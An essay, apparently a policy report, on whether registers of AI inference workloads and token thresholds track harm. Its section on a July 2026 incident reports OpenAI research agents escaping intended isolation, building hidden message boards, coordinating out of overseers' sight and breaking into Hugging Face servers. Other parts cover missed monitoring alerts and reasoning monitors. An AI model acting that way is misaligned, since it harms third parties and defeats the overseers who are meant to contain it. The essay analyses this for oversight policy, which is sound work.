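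Inference is much harder to count when people download a model and run it themselves, and none of that appears in OpenRouter's data. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, on Mozilla.ai's blog, questions OpenRouter's finding that small models are losing ground, noting that models with fewer than 15 billion parameters are built to run efficiently. Many of their users may not need a reseller. There is no good estimate of how much inference people run themselves.

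### Private, foreign and state operators

If a company runs its workloads on accelerators it bought, no cloud provider can report them. In the paper on hardware, Ansari rates cloud providers' billing records as the most readily available source of information, but these records leave out computing on a company's own premises, and nobody adds them up across providers.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* gives a sense of how much hardware is hard to trace. It attributes a "significant minority" of the world's AI compute to owners other than the largest cloud companies, the leading developers and Chinese customers. Its figures for China exclude smuggled chips. Epoch AI's separate list of large data centres and their locations covers less than half of the estimated world total.

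A chip registry, in which manufacturers and sellers report each transfer of advanced AI chips, could help fill this gap. Sastry and colleagues think it could give governments precise information about who owns how much compute. Governments could use the registry to find a bank that had bought 10,000 accelerators, but not to learn what the bank was running on them. Satellites can also help find undeclared data centres by detecting their heat, but most large data centres contain ordinary computers rather than AI chips.

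Monitoring can also miss workloads that cross borders, or count them more than once. Ansari describes a user in one country who sends a request to a provider based in a second. The provider runs it in a data centre in a third, on chips designed in a fourth. If each country counts only what runs on its own territory, the user's country will miss the request. If the first three all count it, their combined total will include it three times. The authority in the user's country could still ask local companies what they buy abroad, but it would have no figures from providers to check their answers against.

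Many countries have few large data centres and depend on others for AI compute. Ansari cites research finding that such countries have little influence over training and can mostly govern only deployment. These countries may be able to list only the companies that have models run for them.

States are the hardest operators to count, because a foreign government won't report what its intelligence agencies run and a country might well exempt its own agencies from reporting. Ansari's survey is the most systematic assessment of what could be done about state operators.

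### Twenty mechanisms against twelve kinds of adversary

Ansari rates each of the twenty mechanisms as adequate, partial, inadequate or not applicable against each of the twelve kinds of adversary. These kinds combine four roles with low, medium or high capability, and states are in the high-capability group.

The table shows how many of the twenty are adequate against users and deployers.

| Adversary's capability | Against a user | Against a deployer |
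|---|---|---|
| Low | 13 | 9 |
| Medium | 6 | 2 |
| High | 3 | 0 |

Ansari rates 17 of the 20 mechanisms as inadequate against a highly capable state that runs models itself, and three as partial. Most of the 20 depend on a commercial platform that applies its own rules honestly, and a state with its own data centres doesn't need one. The three partial mechanisms are attestation by secure hardware, cryptographic signatures on an agent's use of tools, and limits on how many requests a customer can send. Ansari rates request limits as partial because a deployer would still have to go through a platform to reach commercial scale, but that reasoning doesn't seem to apply to a state with enough hardware of its own.

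The ratings are one person's judgement, and Ansari chose the more pessimistic rating when in doubt. Many of the mechanisms, such as filters on a model's output, are unrelated to measuring workloads. But the individual ratings are worse for deployment oversight than the totals suggest. Of the six monitoring mechanisms, only account identity is adequate against any deployer, and only at the lowest level of capability. Token counting isn't adequate against a deployer at any level, because the deployer does the counting.

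A provider's token counts are therefore better evidence about its customers than about the provider itself. To list the companies that run models, an authority would need other evidence, such as hardware purchases, electricity use or inspections.

### Why large workloads are harder to miss

Nobody proposed finding every copy of a model, which answers the objection that monitoring would miss some. Sastry and colleagues say that regulating every deployment is neither feasible nor desirable. They argue that governments could still reach a significant fraction of the compute behind frontier models, because a fairly small number of data centres hold it.

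Ownership of AI compute has become more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. All five are American, so one government could in principle require reports on most of the world's AI hardware. The estimate counts chips used for every purpose, including training models and choosing advertisements, and the five companies' share would be somewhat lower if the data included every owner.

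The number of companies that use this hardware at the largest scale is also small. Epoch AI's central estimates of the hardware available to OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI add up to about 6.1 million H100 equivalents, almost 40 per cent of the estimated 16 million or so working worldwide.

A very large workload leaves traces even if its operator doesn't disclose it. The trillion-token service needs 11,600 accelerators, which draw as much power as roughly 14,000 American homes. Chip sellers, electricity suppliers and technicians would all be involved. Ord points out that inference doesn't have to happen in one place. Spreading it across sites makes each data centre less conspicuous, but the operator still needs the same number of chips. Ord also notes that governments had hoped to gain some influence over developers by speeding up approval of the power plants that giant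 data centres need, but a developer with many smaller sites may not need that help.

This reply weakens as the threshold falls. A customer that uses 10 billion tokens a day needs only about 116 accelerators, which draw as much power as 140 homes. A provider's records will show this use if the customer rents the accelerators or buys the tokens, but accelerators that the customer owns could easily escape notice.

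Ord also expects costly inference to make open-weight models less attractive, since the people who download them have to pay for it. Someone who stole a model would face the same cost. If a model needs 100 times as much compute per task to be dangerous, a group with 32 accelerators can complete only a hundredth as many tasks. So far, the cost hasn't put off developers on OpenRouter, where open-weight models' share has about doubled since late 2025, but those developers pay hosting companies by the token and don't need to buy accelerators.

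Monitoring can miss even large deployments when the operator is outside the authority's jurisdiction. China was processing more than 500 trillion tokens a day in June 2026, and an American or European authority couldn't make the companies responsible report their shares. It could only estimate them from chip sales, satellite images and what the companies publish. Such estimates can be rough even for well-known American companies. Epoch AI's estimate for Google DeepMind ranges from 1 million to 2.5 million H100 equivalents.

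### Ninety per cent of the inference and none of the actors

Coverage can mean two things:

coverage of compute = inference on the register / all inference

coverage of actors = actors of concern on the register / all actors of concern

Suppose a country processes 10 trillion tokens a day. Fifty companies each process more than the reporting threshold of 10 billion, and together they account for 9 trillion. The authority is worried about ten groups, each running one copy of an open-weight model and processing 2 billion tokens a day. The register covers 90 per cent of the country's inference but misses all ten groups, which together account for 0.2 per cent.

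If the authority lowers the threshold to 1 billion tokens a day, another 200 parties, averaging 2.5 billion tokens each, will have to report, and the register should cover 95 per cent. If the ten groups rent their accelerators, they will be among the 250 names, but nothing in their totals will distinguish them from 190 other small users. If they own their accelerators and don't report, the register will have 240 names and cover 94.8 per cent, so the authority would see almost no difference between finding all ten and finding none.

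The result is different if the authority is worried about developers that run huge numbers of agents on their own research. There might be five of these, all well above the higher threshold. If they report honestly, the same register covers 90 per cent of the inference and all the developers the authority is worried about. How much the objection matters therefore depends on whom the authority wants to find and how much harm small deployments can do.

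Coverage of hardware is also easier to estimate than coverage of actors. An authority can roughly compare its register with the amount of hardware in the world. Epoch AI puts that amount at 16 million H100 equivalents, assuming that new chips start work about three months after delivery. If they take six months, the figure is 12 million. A register that accounted for 10.8 million would cover 90 per cent of the lower figure but only 68 per cent of the higher one. The authority cannot make the same comparison for actors, because nobody has a list of the groups missing from the register.

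An authority may also cover a larger share of compute without learning anything about small groups. In what Epoch AI calls a naive illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20 per cent of the world's AI compute, and their share grows by a third each year, reaching 40 per cent after two and a half years and about 80 per cent within five. An authority could then cover most of the world's inference with reports from two companies and be no closer to finding the ten groups.

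### How many companies would report

The world's supply of AI hardware limits the number of very large workloads. If each takes 11,600 accelerators, the world's 16 million H100 equivalents are enough for about 1,400. The five leading developers use more than a third of the hardware, which leaves room for about 850 other workloads. The true number must be much smaller, since much of this compute goes to training and other uses, and some companies are far above the minimum. A threshold of 1 trillion tokens a day would probably apply to dozens of companies worldwide rather than hundreds.

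At 10 billion tokens a day, the same calculation gives an upper limit of almost 140,000 workloads, which is too high to be useful. Google's published figures are more useful. Customers' direct use of its models was about 46 trillion tokens a day in the third quarter of 2026, so at most 4,600 customers could exceed the threshold. Again, the real number is probably far lower, because a few very large customers may account for much of the total.

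Ansari's survey shows why collecting these reports from providers would be easier. Four companies supply much of the advanced inference, while thousands of others buy it from them. The four already count tokens for billing, so their main new expense would be working out which accounts belong to the same customer. They also organise their records differently, so a common format would help them and the authority.

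Ansari argues that President Biden's order showed governments can administer reporting rules based on compute. That claim seems too strong, since the rule that would have made the order's reports routine never became final.

### Staff, competition and relocation

An authority that monitored only a few hundred companies could be small. If 200 companies reported every month and each report took an analyst half a day to check, the work would take 1,200 days a year, or about five or six full-time analysts. With 2,000 companies, it would take more than 50 analysts. Inspections, disputes and estimates of foreign workloads would need more people.

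Some of these people would need rare skills. Unless they knew how a provider caches tokens and how many accelerators a model should need, the authority couldn't tell an honest report from an implausible one. The companies it oversees want to hire the same people, and Epoch AI notes that Meta offered top researchers "enormous compensation packages" in 2025. But checking reports requires data-centre engineers and forensic accountants more than star researchers, and governments can recruit those engineers and accountants more easily.

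Sastry and colleagues list the concentration of power among the risks of compute governance. A reporting duty could add to this risk if it had a large fixed cost. If compliance cost every cloud company $1 million a year, the expense would be trivial for Amazon but serious for a company with $20 million in revenue. Exempting small providers would solve this problem, but it would give customers who wanted to stay off the register a reason to use them. The authority could instead exempt a small provider from the regular paperwork but still require it to report any customer above the threshold. Most small providers would then have nothing to report.

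The cost of compliance alone is unlikely to make large companies move abroad. The trillion-token service spends about $200 million a year on hardware, so even ten compliance staff at $200,000 each would add only 1 per cent to that. A company might still move to keep its workload secret from the government, or from competitors who could benefit from a leak. Inference would also be easier to move than training.

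Sastry and colleagues also warn of "decoupling", in which customers turn to suppliers outside the regulating country's control. This would harm the count more than customers moving their servers but keeping the same supplier. If an American cloud company has to report its large customers wherever its data centres are, a customer that moves its servers from Virginia to Norway stays on the register. But if the customer switches to a foreign cloud company, the authority no longer gets the provider's report and has to rely on the customer's own.

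## Whether deployment size tracks harm

If a workload's size had no connection with the harm it does, an authority would learn nothing about danger from even a perfect register of the largest inference workloads. Deployment oversight requires only that knowing a workload's size improves the authority's estimate of its harm, even if some large workloads are harmless.

Sastry and colleagues expect wider deployment to have more impact, good and bad, but not in simple proportion, because some inferences matter much more than others. Impact also depends on the field in which people use the model, and some users may pose considerably higher risks than others. The relationship between deployment size and impact is therefore "not as clear-cut" as the one between training compute and capability. No study seems to have measured it across many workloads.

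In the simplest case:

expected harm = number of uses × chance of harm per use × size of the harm

A workload's size is a rough guide to the number of uses. How well it predicts expected harm depends on how widely the average harm per use, which is the product of the other two factors, varies between workloads. Suppose that harm per use has a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude, that size has a standard deviation of one, and that the two are unrelated. On a logarithmic scale, the correlation between size and expected harm is then 1/√(1² + 3²), or about 0.32, and size accounts for a tenth of the variation in expected harm. If the two standard deviations were swapped, the correlation would be 0.95, and size would account for nine tenths.

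Size and harm per use may also be related. A large provider can afford better safeguards, which would lower its harm per use, but it may attract more people who want to misuse its models.

### A small service with ten times the expected harm

Suppose service A answers 1 billion requests a day, and 1 request in 10 million does harm of size 1. Its expected harm is 100 a day. Service B answers only 1,000 requests a day, but each has a 1 in 100 million chance of causing a disaster of size 100 million:

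1,000 × 1/100,000,000 × 100,000,000 = 1,000 a day

Deployment B is a millionth the size of Deployment A but has ten times the expected harm. At 1,000 tokens per request, A processes a trillion tokens a day and would be on any register. B processes a million tokens a day, which is a ten-thousandth of the 10-billion-token reporting threshold.

B would also look safe to anyone who checked its record. A does about 36,500 units of harm a year. B causes one disaster every 274 years on average, so it has a 99.6 per cent chance of doing no harm in a given year. An authority that ranked the two by last year's harm would almost always put A first, as it would if it ranked them by size.

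The example depends on a probability that nobody could measure by watching B. If the true chance of disaster were 1 in 10 billion per request, B's expected harm would be 10 a day, a tenth of A's. The comparison therefore shows that size can be a badly misleading guide to harm, but not that small services are usually more dangerous.

### Harms that add up and harms from one event

For some services, such as translation and search, total harm grows with use. A mistranslated menu does almost no harm, while a mistranslated dose on a medicine bottle could be serious, but for any one kind of text, twice as many translations will produce roughly twice as many mistakes. These services handle a great deal of text and do little harm per use, so an authority that inspects the largest deployments first would reach them early and usually find little wrong. Inspecting them might still be worthwhile, because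 at a billion uses a day even a very rare mistake happens often.

The harm from a companion chatbot can build up in one person over months, for instance if the user withdraws from friends and family. Suppose two companion services each handle 100 million messages a day. One has 10 million users who send 10 messages each, and the other has 100,000 users who send 1,000 each. Their workloads are equal, but the second is much more likely to have users who depend on it. China's draft rules on human-like AI addressed this by having providers report how long people spent on a service. A companion may also run on a small model, so its workload would look minor to an authority that measures compute.

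Influence campaigns fit the list even less well. A campaign with 1,000 fake accounts, each publishing 50 posts of 2,000 tokens a day, uses 100 million tokens a day. The opposition party in the privacy example, which writes openly to its own voters, uses 100 times as much. The harm from the fake accounts depends on who reads the posts and whether others share them. Publishing ten times as many posts might mainly increase the campaign's chances of getting caught.

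Biological misuse is the clearest case of harm from a single event. Sastry and colleagues argue for regulating development as well as deployment partly because some models may pose risks out of proportion to the scale or sensitivity of the tasks people give them, and biological misuse is their first example. If somebody used a model to design a new pathogen, the design could spread far beyond the computer that produced it. If the work took 5 million tokens, half of what a programmer with a busy agent uses in a day, it would fall below any plausible threshold.

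Sastry and colleagues make the same argument about sophisticated computer viruses, and about future models that might pursue unintended goals and copy themselves between networks. They add that such risks can arise when a company uses a model only internally. The danger may be greater in that case, because the model could more easily reach private code and its own parameters.

### The attack on Hugging Face

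In July 2026, an internal deployment at OpenAI caused harm outside the company. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, and its agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes most of the attack to an unreleased research model. The agents were running with reduced safeguards, and OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other and from the internet.

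METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent staff to OpenAI to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) finds that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had improvised, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

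This was a small workload. If each of the 1,200 agents wrote 50 tokens a second without pausing, they would have produced about 5.2 billion tokens a day, roughly half the reporting threshold of 10 billion. Under the assumptions used for the trillion-token service, that would take about 60 accelerators. The true figure could be much higher, because agents also read a lot of text and the research model may have been larger. But even ten times as many tokens would have been hard to notice in the total of a company serving about a billion people.

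Heavy activity did produce one warning, but it appeared in server traffic rather than token counts. The agents got their software from a package server, which some had been using as a message board. On 4 July, they sent it so much traffic that it stopped working. OpenAI's security team opened an incident the next day, removed exposed passwords and keys, and later rebuilt the server, which happened to erase the board. OpenAI then resumed the tests. According to OpenAI, the people leading the response didn't know about the board or see what the agents' communication meant. By 8 July, agents had built another board, and three days later they attacked Hugging Face.

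The other warnings were unrelated to volume. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board. Axios reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, and that staff traced it to agents using the board to move through the network but decided not to stop the test. The alert that finally led OpenAI to the agents was about unusual use of credentials. It came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the breach. METR counted the agents only later, from their messages and transcripts.

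Reading the agents' reasoning would probably have worked better than counting their tokens. OpenAI already used software to do this for most of its internal coding agents, but not for these tests. The company says the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but it ran that check itself, after the breach, when it knew what to look for.

OpenAI's investigation also showed that harm per use can vary widely. After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises the infrastructure around it, and found that the rate can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with the instructions and software used for ChatGPT. A public service with these protections could run 100 times as many such tasks as a deployment without them for the same expected number of break-ins. The agents' assignments mattered too. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the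 898 tasks in the test, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board during the attack.

The number of agents mattered once they could communicate. They divided the work and pooled their computing power, which OpenAI says made them much more capable than any of them would have been alone. A thousand isolated agents could use as many tokens as a thousand cooperating ones but pose much less risk.

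A register would have placed OpenAI near the top before any of this happened. Anthropic and Meta, also among the five developers with the most compute, said in the following weeks that their models had hacked real systems during tests too. This is some evidence that the largest users of AI are worth watching, but fairly weak evidence that deployment size in particular matters, because the same companies have the most capable models and would also be on a list based on training compute. Smaller developers may have had similar incidents without noticing or announcing them.

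### Larger budgets and more successful attacks

The agents behind the attack used an exceptional amount of reasoning, and OpenAI found that some took greater risks the longer they reasoned. Experiments have also tested how much a cyber attack's chance of success increases with more inference.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had seven models attack two simulated networks, a corporate network that took 32 steps to break through and an industrial control system that took seven. Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59 per cent and required no special skill from the person running the model. Progress rose with the logarithm of the budget, so each tenfold increase added about the same amount, and AISI saw no sign of a plateau.

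AISI found a similar pattern on a set of narrower cyber tasks. Models solved about 8 per cent of these tasks only with at least 10 million tokens, and some took up to 50 million. It also found that newer models gained more from a larger token budget than older ones did. Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that completed one of the simulated attacks, was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, according to AISI.

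More inference doesn't help with everything. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* reports that every model plateaued on a medical test within the standard token budget. Extra tokens helped most when an agent could check its own work, for instance by running a program or trying an attack. Cyber attacks may therefore be among the harms that extra inference increases most.

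Harm is linked to the token budget for a single task, which can be large even when the attacker's total use is small. At $2 per million tokens, a 100-million-token attempt costs $200. An attacker could make 99 such attempts a day and stay below the threshold of 10 billion tokens. A software company with 1,000 programmers would reach that threshold through ordinary work if each programmer's agents used 10 million tokens a day. An authority could ask providers for the most tokens each customer used on a single task, but an agent rewriting a large program might need as many as one breaking into a network.

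The harm a workload can do also depends on the model. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o from August 2024 completed an average of 1.7 steps of the corporate attack, while Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026 completed 9.8, almost six times as many. An authority that used past workloads to estimate the harm from a workload of a given size would soon have to revise its estimate.

### The criticism of compute thresholds

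These objections resemble an older criticism of training-compute thresholds by the AI researcher Sara Hooker. In Ansari's account, Hooker calls the thresholds shortsighted because they leave out what developers can gain when a model runs and depend on a stable link between training compute and capability. She also argues that more training compute doesn't always bring more risk. Ansari also cites a defence by Pistillo and others, who consider thresholds practical as long as regulators add capability tests and monitoring after release.

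Part of Hooker's criticism supports deployment oversight. If capability depends on how people use a model, authorities have a reason to look at models in use. But an inference threshold would have the same defect as a training threshold, because it would also use an amount of computing as a proxy for risk. The AISI results suggest that the relationship between computing and risk is no more stable for inference than for training.

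Other critics would replace compute with context. Frazier and Reddie (2025), in *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance*, compare a fleet of heavy pickup trucks that careful drivers take through a city at 10 miles an hour with a fleet of small Fiats that inexperienced teenagers drive at 90. The Fiats are less powerful but more dangerous. Similarly, a small model in a sensitive setting can do more harm than a large one in a harmless setting. Their example is a model trained mostly on English-language medical literature from North American hospitals, which may become unreliable when it analyses records from rural clinics in sub-Saharan Africa.

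The driving comparison is mainly an argument against judging models by their training compute, which corresponds to the power of the vehicle. Deployment size is closer to the distance driven. Among drivers of the same kind, those who drove further would tend to have more accidents, but distance wouldn't show that the teenagers were more dangerous than the careful drivers. Deployment size is likewise probably most useful for comparing similar uses. If two companion chatbots have the same model and the same sort of users, the one with ten times the use will probably do more harm. The difference in size between a companion chatbot and a search engine is very little help in judging which does more harm.

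Frazier and Reddie also write that a small system in a sensitive field may do more harm than a high-compute model "confined to a research lab". That may often be true, but the main model in the Hugging Face attack was an internal research model that OpenAI failed to confine. A model's context can change without the operator's permission if the model can break out of the setting that made it seem safe.

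They would still let a high compute figure trigger closer scrutiny of a model's training data and intended uses, and a list of large workloads could serve much the same purpose. Their main alternative is for developers to disclose what data they trained a model on and which uses it suits, perhaps through ratings like those for video games. A clinic could use such a rating to avoid an unsuitable model, but the rating would not show how many clinics were already using one.

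### Other ways to choose whom to watch

The table gives a rough judgement of whether each possible trigger would lead an authority to the cases above in time to act.

| Trigger | Translation and search | Companion chatbots | Influence campaigns | Biological misuse | Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference size | Yes, usually without need | Only the largest | Rarely | No | To the company, not the agents |
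| Training compute | Only if the model is large | Not if the model is small | To the model, not the campaign | For large general models | Perhaps, but the model was unreleased |
| Capability tests | No | Only if they cover emotional dependence | To persuasive models | Yes, if the tests are thorough | Yes, but the attack happened during one |
| Rules for whole companies | If the company is large | Not if the company is small | To the model's developer | To the model's developer | Yes |
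| Rules by sector | Only for sensitive uses | Yes | No, if the operator hides the purpose | No, if the user hides the purpose | No |
| Effects after release | Yes, and they may be minor | Yes, after some harm | If somebody exposes the campaign | Too late | Too late |

Training compute tracks risk best when the danger comes from general capability. Sastry and colleagues consider it a good rough proxy for the risk of general-purpose frontier models, but not necessarily for that of narrow abilities. A specialised biological model, for example, may need little compute to train.

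Capability tests address the danger more directly because they are meant to measure what a model can do. They are the best of these triggers for biological misuse, where waiting for evidence of harm would be unacceptable. But a test with too small a token budget can give false reassurance, as it would have for the cyber tasks that AISI's models solved only with at least 10 million tokens. Testing can also be dangerous, because testers may remove a model's safeguards to see its full abilities, as OpenAI did in July.

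A rule that covered the whole company would have applied to OpenAI's tests as well as its products, regardless of which model the agents used, whether the company had released it, or whether the agents were in training or testing. Lawmakers would still need a measure to decide which companies to cover, such as revenue, research spending or inference workload. Size could therefore be the trigger for such a rule instead of an alternative to it. Any of these measures would leave out a small company with a dangerous product.

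Sector rules work well when the operator has to declare what it is doing, as a hospital or an employer normally does. A list of workloads could show an authority which hospitals use AI most, and sector rules could govern how they use it. Neither would help much with a group that hides its purpose. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) mentions arguments for monitoring use only at businesses that run autonomous agents or work in high-risk industries. It also suggests that a model built into many critical systems could count as a systemic risk under the EU AI Act. That would combine size with context by measuring use only where a failure would matter.

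The most direct approach is to measure harm itself. Stein and colleagues want governments to collect incident reports, and compare this with how the US Food and Drug Administration monitors drugs. The agency combines data on a drug's effects across the population with observations by individual doctors, and can then require a new warning or take the drug off the market. They also note that accident investigations by transport safety boards have sharply reduced deaths, but only in high-income countries. Measuring harm probably does little for a government that can't act on what it finds.

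Incident reports are also hard to compare without figures on deployment size. Suppose one chatbot answers 1 billion requests in a month and causes 50 reported incidents, while another answers 1 million and causes 20. The first has more incidents, but the second has 400 times as many per request. Without the number of requests, an authority might investigate the wrong chatbot. The comparison assumes that people report the same share of incidents for both chatbots, which is unlikely if one is better known.

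### Size as a reason to look

An authority can use size to decide whom to question first without treating size as a measure of risk. For example, a country might have one large service, A, and a million small services that each answer 1,000 requests a day. Every small service except one, B, does as little harm per request as A.

If the authority knows only how large each service is, it should inspect A first. A's expected harm is 100 a day, while that of a small service chosen at random is about 0.0011, even allowing for the chance that it is B. But the total for all the services is about 1,200 a day, of which B accounts for 1,000, so making A perfectly safe would remove only 8 per cent. To find B, the authority would need other information, such as what each service's model can do or who its customers are.

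Deployment size is a better guide to harms that add up with use, which an authority can often see building up and respond to. It is a poor guide to single disasters, which authorities most need to know about in advance because waiting is most dangerous there. Sastry and colleagues recommend compute-based controls only for risks that justify acting before any harm occurs. Deployment oversight imposes no controls, so their recommendation doesn't rule it out, but it is a reason not to attach heavy duties to size alone.

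For a very large developer, the questions an authority asks after learning the deployment's size may matter more than the size itself. In June 2026, an authority could have asked OpenAI which of its internal agents were running without the software that monitors their reasoning. An accurate answer would have included the cyber tests. The authority would have needed staff who knew enough to ask, and someone at OpenAI who knew the answer.

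Treating size as a measure of risk could also discourage safety work. A company that has a second model read everything its agents write may double its inference while making a disaster less likely. OpenAI said after the attack that it was putting significantly more compute into this kind of monitoring. A fee or safety duty that grew with every token would make such monitoring more expensive. If the authority instead treated an increase in inference only as a reason to ask questions, OpenAI could explain that much of it came from monitoring its own agents.
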